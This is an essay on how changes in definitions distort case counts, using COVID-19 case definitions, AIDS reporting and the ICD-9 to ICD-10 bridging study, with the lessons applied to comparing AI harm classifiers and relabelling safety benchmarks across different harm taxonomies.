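The model assumes that infections grow at a steady percentage rate, which appears as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A wider definition raises the line by a step, and the height of the step gives the effect of the new version. Tsang and colleagues fitted separate growth rates for Wuhan, the rest of Hubei province and the rest of China, and let each rate change after the lockdowns that began on 23 January. They also let a new version affect people who had fallen ill up to ten days before it was introduced, because some would still have been waiting for a diagnosis.

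| Version | Start | Main change | Estimated rise in the share counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 January | Required a link to Wuhan, signs of viral pneumonia and genome sequencing | – |
| 2 | 18 January | Accepted a PCR test; dropped the requirement that antibiotics had failed | 7.1 times |
| 3 | 22 January | Changed only the grading of severity | None |
| 4 | 27 January | Accepted links to other affected areas; required fewer clinical signs | 2.8 times |
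| 5 | 4 February | In Hubei, accepted a diagnosis from symptoms and chest imaging | 4.2 times |
| 6 | 18 February | Withdrew the Hubei rule | Not estimated |
| 7 | 3 March | Accepted an antibody test | Not estimated |

Multiplied together, the three factors imply that one case under version 1 corresponds to about 83 under version 5. China had reported 55,508 confirmed cases by 20 February. Tsang and colleagues estimate that the count would have been 232,000 (95% credible interval 161,000 to 359,000) if version 5 had been used throughout and there had been enough tests. The counts for the earliest weeks change the most proportionally. Wuhan had 114 confirmed cases with symptoms by 1 January, compared with an estimated 11,000.

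The changes in definition also made the epidemic seem to spread faster. Before the lockdown, confirmed cases in Wuhan appeared to double every 4.5 days, but the doubling time was 8.7 days after adjusting for the changes.

All of these figures assume that the steps came from the changes in definition. Laboratories were also expanding their testing in those weeks, and a sudden increase in tests would produce the same kind of step. For example, version 5 added a category for patients without a laboratory test, but the model used laboratory-confirmed cases, so those patients cannot themselves account for the factor of 4.2. Tsang and colleagues say that the category freed tests for other people, which may explain part of the step, but the expansion of testing would explain it equally well.

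They also assumed that each change had the same effect in every region. Provinces outside Hubei never had the new category, yet the model applies the factor of 4.2 to them too. This assumption helps raise the count outside Hubei from about 13,000 reported cases to an estimated 50,000. The ten-day allowance matters less, since extending it to 15 days raises the national estimate from 232,000 to 253,000. The 232,000 is therefore an estimate of the cases that a broad definition and ample testing would have found together, and the effect of the wording alone could be much smaller.

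### When a harm taxonomy changes

An operator who has kept a conversation can classify it again, whereas nobody can go back and test a patient from January 2020. When a harm taxonomy changes, the operator should score conversations under both the old and new versions for a time and publish both series. Statisticians do something similar when they code one year's death certificates under two systems.

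Llama Guard's history shows the problems that arise without such an overlap. Some category codes changed meaning between versions 2 and 3. Matching categories by name solves that, but the published scores are harder to reconcile. The table combines F1 scores for version 2's release, as summarised by the hosting company Featherless AI, with those in the Microsoft catalogue entry for version 3.

| F1 score | Llama Guard 1 | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 |
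|---|---|---|---|
| Published for version 2 | 0.665 | 0.915 | – |
| Published for version 3 | – | 0.877 | 0.939 |

Llama Guard 2 has two different scores, probably because the later test covered a wider taxonomy, different material or both. Comparing each version's score from its own release gives an improvement of 0.024 from version 2 to version 3, but on the same test the improvement was 0.062. Part of the 0.062 gain may come from the taxonomy, since according to the catalogue entry a model should do better on a test whose policy matches its own.

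Meta's comparison runs the old model on the new test. An operator who charts flag rates also needs to run the new model with the old taxonomy. Three runs on the same conversations are enough to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new taxonomy, as these invented figures illustrate.

| Model | Taxonomy | Flags per 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 4,000 |
| New | Old | 3,600 |
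| New | New | 4,500 |

The upgrade adds 500 flags, with the new model removing 400 and the new taxonomy adding 900. The middle run, which uses the new model with the old list of categories, is possible with Llama Guard because its prompt contains the list, and Meta says developers can put their own categories there. But a model trained on the new list may not follow the old one faithfully, so people should check a sample of its verdicts.

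The AIDS figures suggest some precautions for the overlap:

- **Judge everything twice.** Subtracting the flags in new categories from the total is not enough. Suppose a classifier names only one category for each message and labels a racist lie about a politician as defamation, a category that version 3 added. Subtraction would remove the message from the old series, although the old taxonomy would have caught it as hate. Health departments lost opportunistic illnesses in the same way once a CD4 count was enough for a report.
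- **Count by the date of the conversation.** An operator who rescans an archive and records the flags by the date of the scan will create a spike like the one in early 1993.
- **Publish the two series separately for each language and product.** One overall ratio could mislead as badly as the national ratio would have for Colorado and North Carolina.
- **Watch the categories whose rules stayed the same.** If their flags also rise when the same model classifies new conversations, the material has probably changed, much as the rise among children pointed to real growth in AIDS.

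The CD4 criterion mostly brought forward AIDS cases that would have counted later anyway, so its effect on the annual total faded. When a harm taxonomy gains a category, the increase is likely to last, because the newly counted content would not have met the old definition later. A false claim about voting dates, for example, does not become hate speech over time. Extending the overlap between the old and new classifiers will therefore not make their counts converge.

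If the operator has deleted the old conversations, or if the old classifier is no longer available and no other model can imitate it, the fallback is to estimate the old series with a model. This requires a sample judged under both taxonomies, and it assumes that the two sets of judgments were related in the same way during the missing period. New kinds of misuse can break that assumption, as new drugs did for AIDS. An operator who has kept only daily totals is in the same position as Tsang and colleagues, and cannot separate the effect of a wider definition from that of a more sensitive classifier. Operators could avoid most of this guesswork by keeping a random sample of conversations from each month, where privacy rules allow it.

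## Causes of death coded twice: the move from ICD-9 to ICD-10

Between 1998 and 1999, recorded deaths from influenza and pneumonia in the United States fell by 31%, from 91,871 to 63,686. Almost all of this fall resulted from the country's switch in 1999 from the ninth to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD), the WHO system that assigns a code to every cause of death. Statisticians at CDC could separate the effect of the switch from a change in mortality because they had the 1996 death certificates coded under both revisions. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001) report the first results of this bridging study in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*.

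### One set of certificates, two revisions

On a death certificate, the doctor writes the chain of events that led to death in one part and any other contributing conditions in another. Coders then select a single underlying cause, the disease or injury that started the chain. ICD-10 has about 8,000 categories, compared with about 5,000 in ICD-9, and changed the rules for selecting the underlying cause. Pneumonia often results from another illness, and ICD-10 has coders select a much wider range of these illnesses over pneumonia, so a death with both heart disease and pneumonia on the certificate now counts as a death from heart disease.

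The study measured the combined effect of the new categories and the new rules in five steps:

1. Start with the 2.3 million certificates from 1996, which already had ICD-9 codes.
2. Run the same electronic records through ICD-10 versions of the coding software. One program assigns a code to each condition on the certificate, and another applies the selection rules.
3. Set aside the certificates that the software rejects, for coding by hand, and those whose cause of death was still under investigation when the state first submitted them.
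4. Sort both sets of codes into the same list of 113 causes.
5. For each cause, divide the ICD-10 count by the ICD-9 count.

In the fourth step, the statisticians assigned ICD-9 codes to each entry in the new US list before counting, so that a change in grouping would not look like a change in coding. The older list had one entry for accidents and adverse effects of medical care, and the newer list separates them. Miniño and Anderson point out in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability* that dividing the new count of accidents by the old combined count would show a fall even if every certificate had kept its code.

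The fifth step gives the comparability ratio:

C = deaths assigned to the cause under ICD-10 / deaths assigned to it under ICD-9.

The first results covered 1,852,671 deaths, or 80% of the total. The software had rejected about a fifth of the certificates, and staff had coded only 13,703 of those by hand in time.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Ratio | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
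| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.5536 | 0.0071 |
| Septicaemia | 17,791 | 21,258 | 1.1949 | 0.0042 |
| All cancers | 461,544 | 464,688 | 1.0068 | 0.0002 |
| Kidney cancer | 9,521 | 9,521 | 1.0000 | 0.0022 |
| Homicide | 12,308 | 12,287 | 0.9983 | 0.0006 |
| Viral hepatitis | 1,346 | 1,123 | 0.8343 | 0.0120 |
| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.6982 | 0.0018 |

More deaths were assigned to Alzheimer's disease under ICD-10 because ICD-9 had required a definite diagnosis. If a doctor wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia", ICD-9 coders put the death under presenile dementia, whereas ICD-10 coders count any mention of Alzheimer's. Among 1996 deaths, the change moved Alzheimer's disease from outside the ten leading causes to eighth place. Septicaemia gained deaths that ICD-9 had assigned to pneumonia, as well as deaths from septic shock, which ICD-9 had placed among ill-defined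 conditions.

The standard error measures how much the ratio would typically vary between random samples of this size. It depends on how many records moved in each direction, because records that both revisions treat alike add little uncertainty. A standard approximation is

standard error ≈ √[both × (C − 1)² + old only × C² + new only] / old total,

where "both" is the number of records that both revisions assign to the cause, and "old only" and "new only" are the numbers that just one of them does. For kidney cancer, C is exactly 1, so the first term disappears and the standard error depends only on the records that moved. Working backwards from 0.0022 gives about 440 deaths, or 220 in each direction. Anencephaly, a fatal malformation of the brain, also has a ratio of 1, with 299 infant deaths under each revision, but its standard error is zero because no deaths moved.

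### A rise that disappears

To compare figures across the switch, an analyst multiplies the ICD-9 count by the ratio. For influenza and pneumonia in 1998, 91,871 × 0.6982 gives 64,144 deaths, so the fall to 63,686 in 1999 is 0.7%. The adjustment can also reverse a trend. The Commonwealth of Massachusetts report *Massachusetts Deaths 1999* gives an adjusted figure of 2,023 deaths from these causes in 1998, which implies an original count of about 2,900. The state recorded 2,176 in 1999, so an apparent fall of a quarter becomes a rise of 8%.

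Wisconsin's septicaemia figures show the opposite problem, a false rise. The state recorded 317 deaths in 1998 and 376 in 1999, an increase of 19%. An analyst unaware of the revision would find this increase statistically significant at the 5% level. *ICD-10/ICD-9 Comparability Ratios for 113 Selected Causes of Death*, a guide from the state's health department, adjusts for the revision by multiplying the 1998 count by 1.1949, which gives 379 deaths, slightly more than the 1999 count.

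The guide's range for the adjusted figure, 375 to 383, is much too narrow because it covers only the uncertainty in the ratio. Deaths also vary by chance from year to year. A count of 317 has a standard error of about 18 (its square root), or 5.6%, compared with only 0.35% for the ratio. The formula in Anderson and colleagues' report combines the two errors and gives a range of about 337 to 421. Wisconsin's conclusion still holds, but by the guide's method a count of 390 in 1999 would have looked like a real increase when chance could easily explain it.

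### Records that move both ways

The ratio is a net figure, so a cause can lose many records, gain as many others and still have a ratio of 1. *The impact on relative risk estimates of inconsistencies between ICD-9 and ICD-10* (Richardson, 2006) counts these losses and gains in the final version of the double-coded file, which has both codes for 2,296,922 deaths.

| Cause of death | Under both revisions | ICD-9 only | ICD-10 only | Ratio | Share of ICD-9 deaths that left |
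|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer | 147,147 | 4,426 | 2,059 | 0.98 | 3% |
| Alcoholic liver disease | 10,420 | 1,542 | 1,551 | 1.00 | 13% |
| Malnutrition | 2,492 | 1,015 | 1,043 | 1.01 | 29% |
| Renal failure | 21,255 | 969 | 8,232 | 1.33 | 4% |

The switch to ICD-10 moved 29% of malnutrition deaths to other causes, and a similar number of different deaths replaced them, so the ratio for malnutrition shows slightly less change than the ratio for lung cancer. The national total for malnutrition would hardly change, but a researcher studying who dies of malnutrition would be looking at a substantially different group of people. Similarly, the guard models in RAG-Safety-Bench had similar flag rates but flagged different answers.

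### Other groups and other years

A ratio for the whole population may be wrong for part of it. For septicaemia, the ratio is 1.19 overall and 1.38 among infants, although the infant figure is based on only 121 deaths under ICD-9. For strokes and other cerebrovascular diseases, the ratio is 1.06 overall but 0.47 among infants. ICD-10 reclassified a type of brain damage in newborns as a birth injury, which lowered the infant count but barely affected the overall count, because most of the people counted are adults.

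One ratio may not suit every group, although in principle it should suit most, because coders apply the same rules to everybody. People in different groups die of different combinations of conditions, and a different rule may apply to each combination. CDC's *Comparability ratio*, updated in September 2026, still warns that the ratios may not suit figures broken down by age, race or sex.

Ratios also differ between countries. *A Novel Time Series Approach to Bridge Coding Changes* estimates that the switch to ICD-10 multiplied deaths from infectious diseases by 1.22 in Canada and 1.26 in Italy but by 0.92 in the Netherlands, where the change was not statistically significant. These estimates come from breaks in each country's annual figures, not from double coding, so a real change in mortality at the same time could affect them.

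A ratio can also go out of date. Washington State warns in its guide to the ratios that they may not hold over long periods because doctors' and coroners' reporting habits change. In the clearest case, doctors wrote "Alzheimer's-type dementia" more often each year, which increased the number of deaths that only ICD-10 counts as Alzheimer's disease.

| Year | Alzheimer's disease under ICD-9 | Presenile dementia under ICD-9 | Approximate ratio |
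|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 21,397 | 11,877 | 1.56 |
| 1997 | 22,475 | 13,622 | 1.61 |
| 1998 | 22,725 | 15,672 | 1.69 |

The last column divides the sum of the two counts by the first count, since ICD-10 moves nearly all presenile dementia to Alzheimer's disease. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the ratio for 1999 could be as high as 1.8 or 1.9. In Wisconsin, Alzheimer's deaths rose from 513 in 1998 to 1,169 in 1999. Adjusting for the coding change leaves a rise of 47% with the 1996 ratio of 1.55, or 20% with a ratio of 1.9.

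### Hard cases and coding errors

The first results left out a fifth of the certificates. The software had rejected those with unfamiliar wording and those that mentioned certain causes, including maternal deaths and some injuries, so the missing certificates were not a random sample. The statisticians expected little bias for most causes and withheld the ratios they considered unreliable.

One of the withheld ratios was for accidental poisoning. Wisconsin's guide, which relied on figures from December 2000, had already used a ratio of 0.89 for it. CDC's final ratio, based on nearly all the certificates, is 1.04. Wisconsin recorded 143 such deaths in 1998 and 139 in 1999. Adjusting the 1998 count by the early ratio gives a 9% rise, while adjusting it by the final ratio gives a 6% fall.

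The final ratio for Alzheimer's disease is 1.58, slightly above the first estimate of 1.55. If the certificates in the first batch kept their codes, the ratio among those added later was about 1.8. These later certificates were the hardest to process, and the new definition affected them most.

The ratio also reflects coding errors. The number of deaths attributed to bacterial sepsis of the newborn fell by 9% under ICD-10, mainly because of errors in the new software, and Anderson and colleagues expected it to rise once programmers had fixed them. A revision's rules and software can also change while it is in use. According to Britain's Office for National Statistics, one rule change within ICD-10 increased the number of deaths attributed to diabetes in England and Wales by 6.8%. When England and Wales adopted another update along with new software in 2011, the office coded 11% of certificates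 under both the old and new systems, as Danilova notes in a presentation. Operators of harm classifiers could likewise run a small bridging study for each update, not only when they replace a whole taxonomy.

### When the definition differs between the groups compared

Changing definitions can also distort comparisons between groups. Richardson considers a study of workers exposed to some hazard, in which each death keeps the code from the ICD revision in force at the time. If exposure was more common in earlier decades, more of the exposed workers' deaths have ICD-9 codes. The exposed and unexposed groups then have different definitions of the disease under study.

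To calculate the bias, Richardson treats ICD-10 as the reference definition and measures the sensitivity of ICD-9 against it. Of the 29,487 deaths coded as renal failure under ICD-10, 21,255 (72%) were also coded that way under ICD-9. In the most extreme case, all the exposed workers' deaths have ICD-9 codes and all the other workers' deaths have ICD-10 codes. The study then counts only 72% of the renal failure deaths among exposed workers, so a true relative risk of 2.0 appears as 1.4. If the codes are reversed, the relative risk is multiplied by 1/0.72 and appears as 2.8. For lung cancer, the estimate is off by at most about 2%.

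Real studies are less extreme. If 60% of exposed workers' deaths and 40% of other workers' deaths have ICD-9 codes, the relative risk for renal failure comes out 6% too low. If the percentages are equal, the bias disappears because both groups lose the same share of deaths. For causes whose coding changed a lot, Richardson recommends recoding every death certificate to one revision.

A developer can make the same error by comparing a new chatbot's harm rate with a figure published for an older one. Suppose both chatbots give harmful answers 10% of the time under the current taxonomy, but the taxonomy used for the older test covers only 72% of those answers and no others. The older chatbot's published rate would be 7.2%, so it would seem safer. Scoring both chatbots under the same taxonomy, old or new, would remove this error, provided the older taxonomy misses the same share of each chatbot's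 harmful answers. That share may differ if one chatbot tends to fail on fraud and the other on hate speech.

### A bridging study for two harm taxonomies

A bridging study for harm classifiers would have the same prompts labeled under taxonomy A and taxonomy B. People should label at least a large part of the sample, so that the study measures the effect of the definitions without adding the errors of a particular classifier.

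The sampled prompts should come from the service or benchmark whose figures need converting, since the ratio depends on the mix of material. When harm is rare, a simple random sample wastes most of the labellers' time, so an operator could sample flagged and unflagged prompts at different rates and weight the results. If existing classifiers flag 20,000 of a million prompts, and the labellers judge 5,000 flagged and 5,000 unflagged ones, each flagged prompt they judge stands for 4 prompts and each unflagged one for 196. The flagged group should include everything that either the old or the new classifier flags, because the old classifier's flags alone would miss most of what taxonomy B adds. Prompts that are hard to judge must stay in the sample, as the Alzheimer's figures suggest. If labellers can't decide on some of them, the analyst can calculate the ratio twice, counting those prompts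 first as harmful and then as harmless.

The same people should apply both taxonomies, because differences between two teams could be mistaken for differences between the definitions. But people who remember their first answer may repeat it. *Misclassification of causes of death among a small all-autopsied group* describes a partial solution. One professional coder classified both the autopsy reports and the death certificates of the same deceased people, but on separate occasions and without knowing the autopsy findings when coding the certificates. For harm labels, half of the labellers could start with one taxonomy and half with the other, then switch after some weeks and label the prompts in a new order. Nobody should see the other set of labels while labelling.

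Some labels will change simply because people are inconsistent, so the labellers should also judge part of the sample twice under the same taxonomy. If r is the share of labels that change on this repeat and d is the share that the definitions really change, then

observed share that changes = d + r − 2dr,

assuming that slips are random and equally likely on every prompt. If 8% of labels change between A and B, and 2% change on the repeat, d is 6.25%. The other changes, more than a fifth of the total, are noise. The American study had less need of this check because software did most of the coding and gives the same answer each time.

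Two people should label each prompt under each taxonomy, and a third should settle any disagreement by applying that taxonomy alone. The adjudicator should not reconcile A with B, because the study measures the differences between them. Recording the disagreements is also useful. If labellers disagree often under B but rarely under A, B's wording may need work before anyone calculates a ratio from it.

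**Results by category.** The main result should be a table with A's categories as rows, B's as columns and the number of prompts in each cell, including a row and a column for "not harmful". The table shows how many prompts moved and where they went. Before calculating ratios, the analyst has to group the categories so that they match, as CDC did with its list of 113 causes. For instance, the analyst would need to compare ShieldGemma's single category for dangerous content with several of Llama Guard's combined. A category with no counterpart, such as Defamation, has no ratio, so the analyst can only report how many prompts it adds.

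Labellers should mark every category that applies, even if the classifier reports only one. Much of the pneumonia shift came from a rule about which of two conditions takes priority, and a study that recorded only the final category could not trace a shift to such a rule. Richardson found that counting every condition on the certificate made the two revisions slightly more consistent.

The level of detail in the categories affects measured agreement. *Systematic review of statistics on causes of deaths in hospitals* cites 77% agreement between certificates and reviewers in a Swedish study that used a short list of causes, and 41% in a Sri Lankan study that used detailed ICD-10 codes. It warns that such figures are not directly comparable, because a longer list offers more ways to disagree. A bridging study should report results for both broad groups of harm and individual categories.

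Small categories need special care. The American study generally withheld a ratio if either count was below 20. *Pediatric complex chronic conditions classification system version 2*, which compares ICD-9 and ICD-10 versions of a list of childhood illnesses, gives a ratio of 1.00 for a category with six deaths under each version, with a 95% interval of 0.32 to 3.10. That interval matches the result of a formula for two unrelated groups of six. The full table of counts would show whether both versions found the same six children. If they did, the evidence for a ratio near 1 is stronger than the interval suggests, but six records are still too few to rule out a difference.

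### Ten thousand prompts

In a hypothetical bridging study of 10,000 prompts, taxonomy A covers 1,000, taxonomy B covers 1,200, and both cover 700. For simplicity, the labels contain no errors.

| | Harmful under B | Not harmful under B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful under A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Not harmful under A | 500 | 8,500 | 9,000 |
| Total | 1,200 | 8,800 | 10,000 |

The comparability ratio is 1,200 / 1,000, or 1.2. With the formula above, its standard error is 0.031, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.14 to 1.26. A study of 1,000 prompts with the same proportions would have an interval of about 1.01 to 1.39, which barely excludes 1 and so would barely show that B is wider.

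The total rises by 200, but 800 prompts change label. Only A covers 300 of these, and only B covers the other 500. The two taxonomies agree on 92% of the prompts, compared with 80.4% expected by chance, so kappa is (0.92 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804), or about 0.59.

A breakdown by subject might look like this:

| Subject | Both | A only | B only | Ratio | F1 of A's labels against B's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
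| Violence and weapons | 400 | 50 | 50 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Hate and harassment | 200 | 50 | 250 | 1.80 | 0.57 |
| Sexual content | 100 | 200 | 100 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Defamation | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |
| All | 700 | 300 | 500 | 1.20 | 0.64 |

The overall ratio of 1.2 fits none of the four subjects and would be wrong for a service with a different mix of them. If 600 of 1,000 prompts harmful under A concerned hate and the other 400 concerned violence, B would cover about 1,480 of that service's prompts, whereas the overall ratio would give 1,200. An operator should convert each category with its own ratio and then add up the results. These ratios convert only totals. Finding out which prompts change label requires relabeling them, as several AI research teams have done with existing datasets. Epidemiologists reconciling many studies and several definitions use regression instead of a single ratio.

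### The ceiling on a benchmark score

Suppose a developer builds a classifier that applies taxonomy A without a single mistake, and a benchmark scores it against labels made under B. The classifier flags 1,000 prompts, of which B's annotators call 700 harmful, so its precision is 70%. It finds 700 of their 1,200 harmful prompts, so its recall is 58%. Its F1 score is

F1 = 2 × both / (A total + B total) = 1,400 / 2,200 = 0.64.

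A classifier that follows A exactly scores 0.64 on this benchmark, so any classifier that scores higher must depart from A somewhere. A reader of a leaderboard would take 0.64 for a mediocre score. The next table compares this classifier with three others that make mistakes under A.

| Classifier | F1 against A's labels | F1 against B's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Follows A perfectly | 1.00 | 0.64 |
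| Misses 100 of A's prompts and wrongly flags 100 others, both spread evenly | 0.90 | 0.58 |
| Makes as many mistakes, but all its misses are prompts that only A covers | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| Flags all of A's prompts and 200 that only B covers | 0.91 | 0.75 |

For the second classifier, dividing the benchmark score by the ceiling gives 0.58 / 0.64, or about 0.91, which is close to its true score under A. The correction works because this classifier's mistakes are unrelated to the differences between the taxonomies. The third classifier is no more accurate than the second, but the same division gives it a perfect score because B's annotators also permit every prompt it misses. The fourth scores above the ceiling because it flags prompts that A permits. The ceiling is therefore a reference point for reading a score, and dividing by it gives only a rough correction.

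An analyst can measure the ceiling without running the classifier. Annotators relabel a sample of the benchmark under the classifier's own taxonomy, and the analyst scores their labels against the benchmark's as if they were a classifier's output. Inconsistent labelling will lower the result somewhat, which is another reason to measure how often annotators disagree with themselves. Each taxonomy has its own ceiling on each benchmark. A measured ceiling would help show how much Llama Guard 4's taxonomy contributed to its low position in Harsh and colleagues' ranking.

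How much the ceiling matters depends on what the score is used for. Suppose one classifier scores 0.60 against a ceiling of 0.64, and another scores 0.75 against a ceiling of 0.90. The first probably follows its own taxonomy more faithfully. An operator who wants to enforce the benchmark's definition should still choose the second, because users experience the mismatch the same way whatever its cause. A developer deciding what to fix would mainly need to change the taxonomy of the first classifier and reduce the errors of the second.

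## AI safety datasets mapped and relabelled to a common taxonomy

A bridging study needs labellers and weeks of work. A crosswalk table, which matches the categories of one taxonomy to those of another, takes much less work. AI safety researchers use such tables to score classifiers with different taxonomies on one benchmark, and to pool datasets that use different labels. Where a table fails, they have to relabel the individual items.

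### Matching one list to another

RabakBench is a safety benchmark for the languages of Singapore. It has 1,341 texts in Singlish, the local English-based creole, with translations into Chinese, Malay and Tamil. Its six categories are hate, insults, sexual content, physical violence, self-harm and other misconduct, and four of them have two levels of severity. To test 13 harm classifiers on it, Chua, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Localization*, compared the official definitions and matched the classifiers' categories to their own. Two classifiers needed no matching, because WildGuard gives only an overall verdict and OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes RabakBench's taxonomy as part of its input. The table shows some of the matches for the other 11.

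| Classifier | Its category | RabakBench category |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | Toxicity, Severe Toxicity, Insult, Profanity | Insults |
| Azure AI Content Safety | Hate | Insults or hate |
| Llama Guard 4 | Violent Crimes | Violence and misconduct (level 2) |
| Llama Guard 4 | Defamation | Insults |
| Llama Guard 4 | Specialised Advice, Privacy, Intellectual Property, Elections | None |
| Qwen3Guard | Unethical Acts | Hate (level 1), insults and misconduct (level 1) |
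| ShieldGemma | Dangerous Content | Misconduct (both levels) |

Labels are easy to convert when several source categories map to one category in the common taxonomy. For example, any text that Perspective API flags as profanity gets the label "insult". Azure's hate category maps to two common categories and Qwen3Guard's Unethical Acts maps to three, so someone has to read each text to choose between them.

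Chua and colleagues left out classifier categories that have no counterpart in RabakBench, such as Intellectual Property. Some RabakBench levels also have no counterpart in a classifier's taxonomy, and these gaps are harder to notice. The lower level of RabakBench's sexual category covers texts unsuitable for minors, and one of its examples is "Let's talk about how condoms work". The table matches Llama Guard's Sexual Content only to the higher level, so no Llama Guard category covers that sentence. Llama Guard also has no counterpart for the lower level of misconduct, which includes spreading rumours about somebody.

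RabakBench's main score measures only whether a classifier flagged a text under any matched category. Chua and colleagues acknowledge that their matches are imprecise and consider this yes/no score more reliable than scores for each category. The yes/no score removes disputes about which category applies, but it still counts Llama Guard as wrong if it leaves the sentence about condoms unflagged, as its own taxonomy requires. Such texts lower the highest score Llama Guard can get while following its taxonomy.

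Some matches are also debatable. ShieldGemma's Dangerous Content category maps only to misconduct, so ShieldGemma has no counterpart for self-harm or violence. But Google's rule covers content that harms the user or other people, so another team could reasonably have mapped the category to those two as well.

Categories with the same name can differ in ways that a mapping table does not show. RabakBench's labelling instructions do not treat sexuality as a protected trait in Singapore, so they classify slurs about it as insults. A classifier that does treat it as protected would label the same slurs as hate, and so disagree with RabakBench even though the table matches their hate categories.

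### Categories with nowhere to go

*SalamahBench* (Abdelnasser, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) gathers harmful prompts from Arabic and English datasets and sorts them by MLCommons' hazard taxonomy. It contains 8,270 prompts, each in standard Arabic and five regional varieties. It leaves out one of the 12 MLCommons categories, Specialised Advice, because an answer in that category can be safe if it includes a disclaimer, and current classifiers cannot check this reliably.

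The resulting taxonomy has 11 named categories and a group called "Others", which holds prompts that match no category cleanly and prompts whose assigned category a human reviewer rejected. Ten of the 14 categories in X-Safety, one of the source datasets, ended up in "Others". X-Safety's taxonomy mixes kinds of harm with styles of attack, such as role-play instructions. A role-play attack might ask for a bomb recipe or a fraud script, so the label doesn't identify the harm.

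The "Others" prompts count towards the overall harm rate but not towards the average across categories. That average gives every named category equal weight, however small, so decisions about a few prompts can change it substantially. For the Arabic model ALLaM 2, the average harm rate on Moroccan Arabic prompts was 8.3%. Without the Intellectual Property category, it would have been about 5.1%.

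A match that works for one dataset may not work for another. AdvBench, one of the English sources, had no categories, so Abdelnasser and colleagues had Qwen3Guard assign provisional ones and people check every prompt. The prompts Qwen3Guard had put under Politically Sensitive Topics consistently fitted MLCommons' definition of defamation, so the team moved them there. For RabakBench, Chua and colleagues left that Qwen3Guard category unmatched, and they matched Llama Guard's Defamation, which follows MLCommons, to insults. An analyst who chained the two mappings would match politically sensitive topics to insults, which neither team did.

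Sometimes the source labels do not describe kinds of harm. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (Onuoha, Sunu and Sikiru, 2026) audited 20 datasets in Hausa, Swahili and French against six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. One dataset grades speech as derogatory, exclusionary or dangerous, and another sorts it into hate, abusive and neutral. Neither set of labels corresponds one-to-one with the six categories.

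Onuoha and colleagues also found a carefully made Swahili test, part of an exercise run by several governments' AI institutes, that covers fraud and leaks of sensitive information by AI agents. It matches none of the six categories. They reported it separately as a boundary case, because a reader who saw only that the test existed might conclude that somebody had evaluated AI safety in Swahili. They also found no data on self-harm or sexual content written originally in Hausa or Swahili, so those cells in their comparison are empty.

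### What a table can and cannot convert

When one category splits into several, a table can convert its total if someone has measured the proportions. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 prompts in one "sexual" category, which MLCommons' taxonomy divides into three. Labellers read a random 200 and assign 150 to Sexual Content, 40 to Sex-Related Crimes and 10 to Child Sexual Exploitation. The best estimates for all 1,000 prompts are 750, 200 and 50. The estimate of 50 is uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 27 to 90 prompts.

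Like comparability ratios, these shares convert only totals, and only for similar material. For the same three-way split, SalamahBench used two AI judges instead of a table. The judges reread every prompt in the broad sexual category and chose among the three narrower ones.

Another weakness of tables is that they match written definitions rather than the labels annotators assigned. Annotators may not have followed the definition, or it may have left decisions to their own judgment.

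### Similar definitions of hate speech

Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024), in *DEFVERIFY*, examined how closely labels follow definitions in six widely used English hate speech datasets. They broke each definition into aspects, such as which groups can be targets, whether dominant groups count, and whether the definition includes slurs and stereotypes. The definitions left many aspects unmentioned. The researchers then trained small language models on each dataset and checked whether the models' predictions matched that dataset's definition.

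Hate speech datasets and the models trained on them often did not follow the datasets' own definitions. One dataset, DGHS, excludes attacks on white people from hate speech, but models trained on it flagged such attacks anyway. This is probably because 746 of its training texts containing the word "white" are labelled as hate and only 394 are not. Many of the texts labelled as hate express white superiority. Another dataset, MHSC, accepts men as possible targets, but its annotators labelled one text calling men trash as hate and two similar texts as not hate.

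Khurana and colleagues also tested whether a model trained on one dataset could find the hate speech in another. Models did no better when the two datasets had similar definitions than when they had different ones. The model trained on DGHS did best everywhere. It found about 90% of the hate speech in one dataset and 95% in another, although both datasets' definitions omit most of the aspects that DGHS specifies.

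This result is weaker evidence against the importance of definitions than it appears. The test measured how much hate speech each model found but not its false alarms, so it favoured models that flag readily. In DGHS, 54% of the texts are hate speech, compared with 6% in one of the other datasets, so a model trained on DGHS would learn to flag more. When Khurana and colleagues trained on a version of DGHS with less hate speech, performance on the other datasets fell significantly. The share of hate speech in the training data may therefore have hidden an effect of the definitions. The study still shows that a dataset's written definition is a poor guide to how its labels will work in practice.

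### Relabelling nine datasets

Relabelling avoids both problems, because somebody judges every item afresh under one taxonomy. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, did this for GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples from nine datasets. The samples range from single prompts to records of AI agents at work. The team began with a table, merging overlapping categories into 19 and then into 15, but judged that converting the old labels directly would introduce mismatches and noise. They relabelled everything in two stages:

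1. Three language models from different companies (Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 Mini and Claude 4.5 Haiku) each decided whether a sample was safe and, if not, which of the 15 categories it violated. If all three agreed on both points, their answer became the label. This settled 20,133 samples.
2. People decided the other 12,327, with the definitions and typical examples in front of them.

Requiring three models to match on both the safety label and the categories is a demanding standard. More than a third of the unsafe samples belong to several categories, so a sample that all three models labelled unsafe could easily still go to a person because one model had added a category.

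Mo and colleagues describe GuardZoo as human-annotated, but 62% of its labels were accepted without human review because three models agreed on them. These labels are less reliable if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each model is wrong about the safety of one sample in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three will be wrong together on one sample in a thousand, or about 32 in the whole benchmark. But if 3% of the samples mislead all three models in the same way, about 970 labels will be wrong, nearly 5% of those accepted without review.

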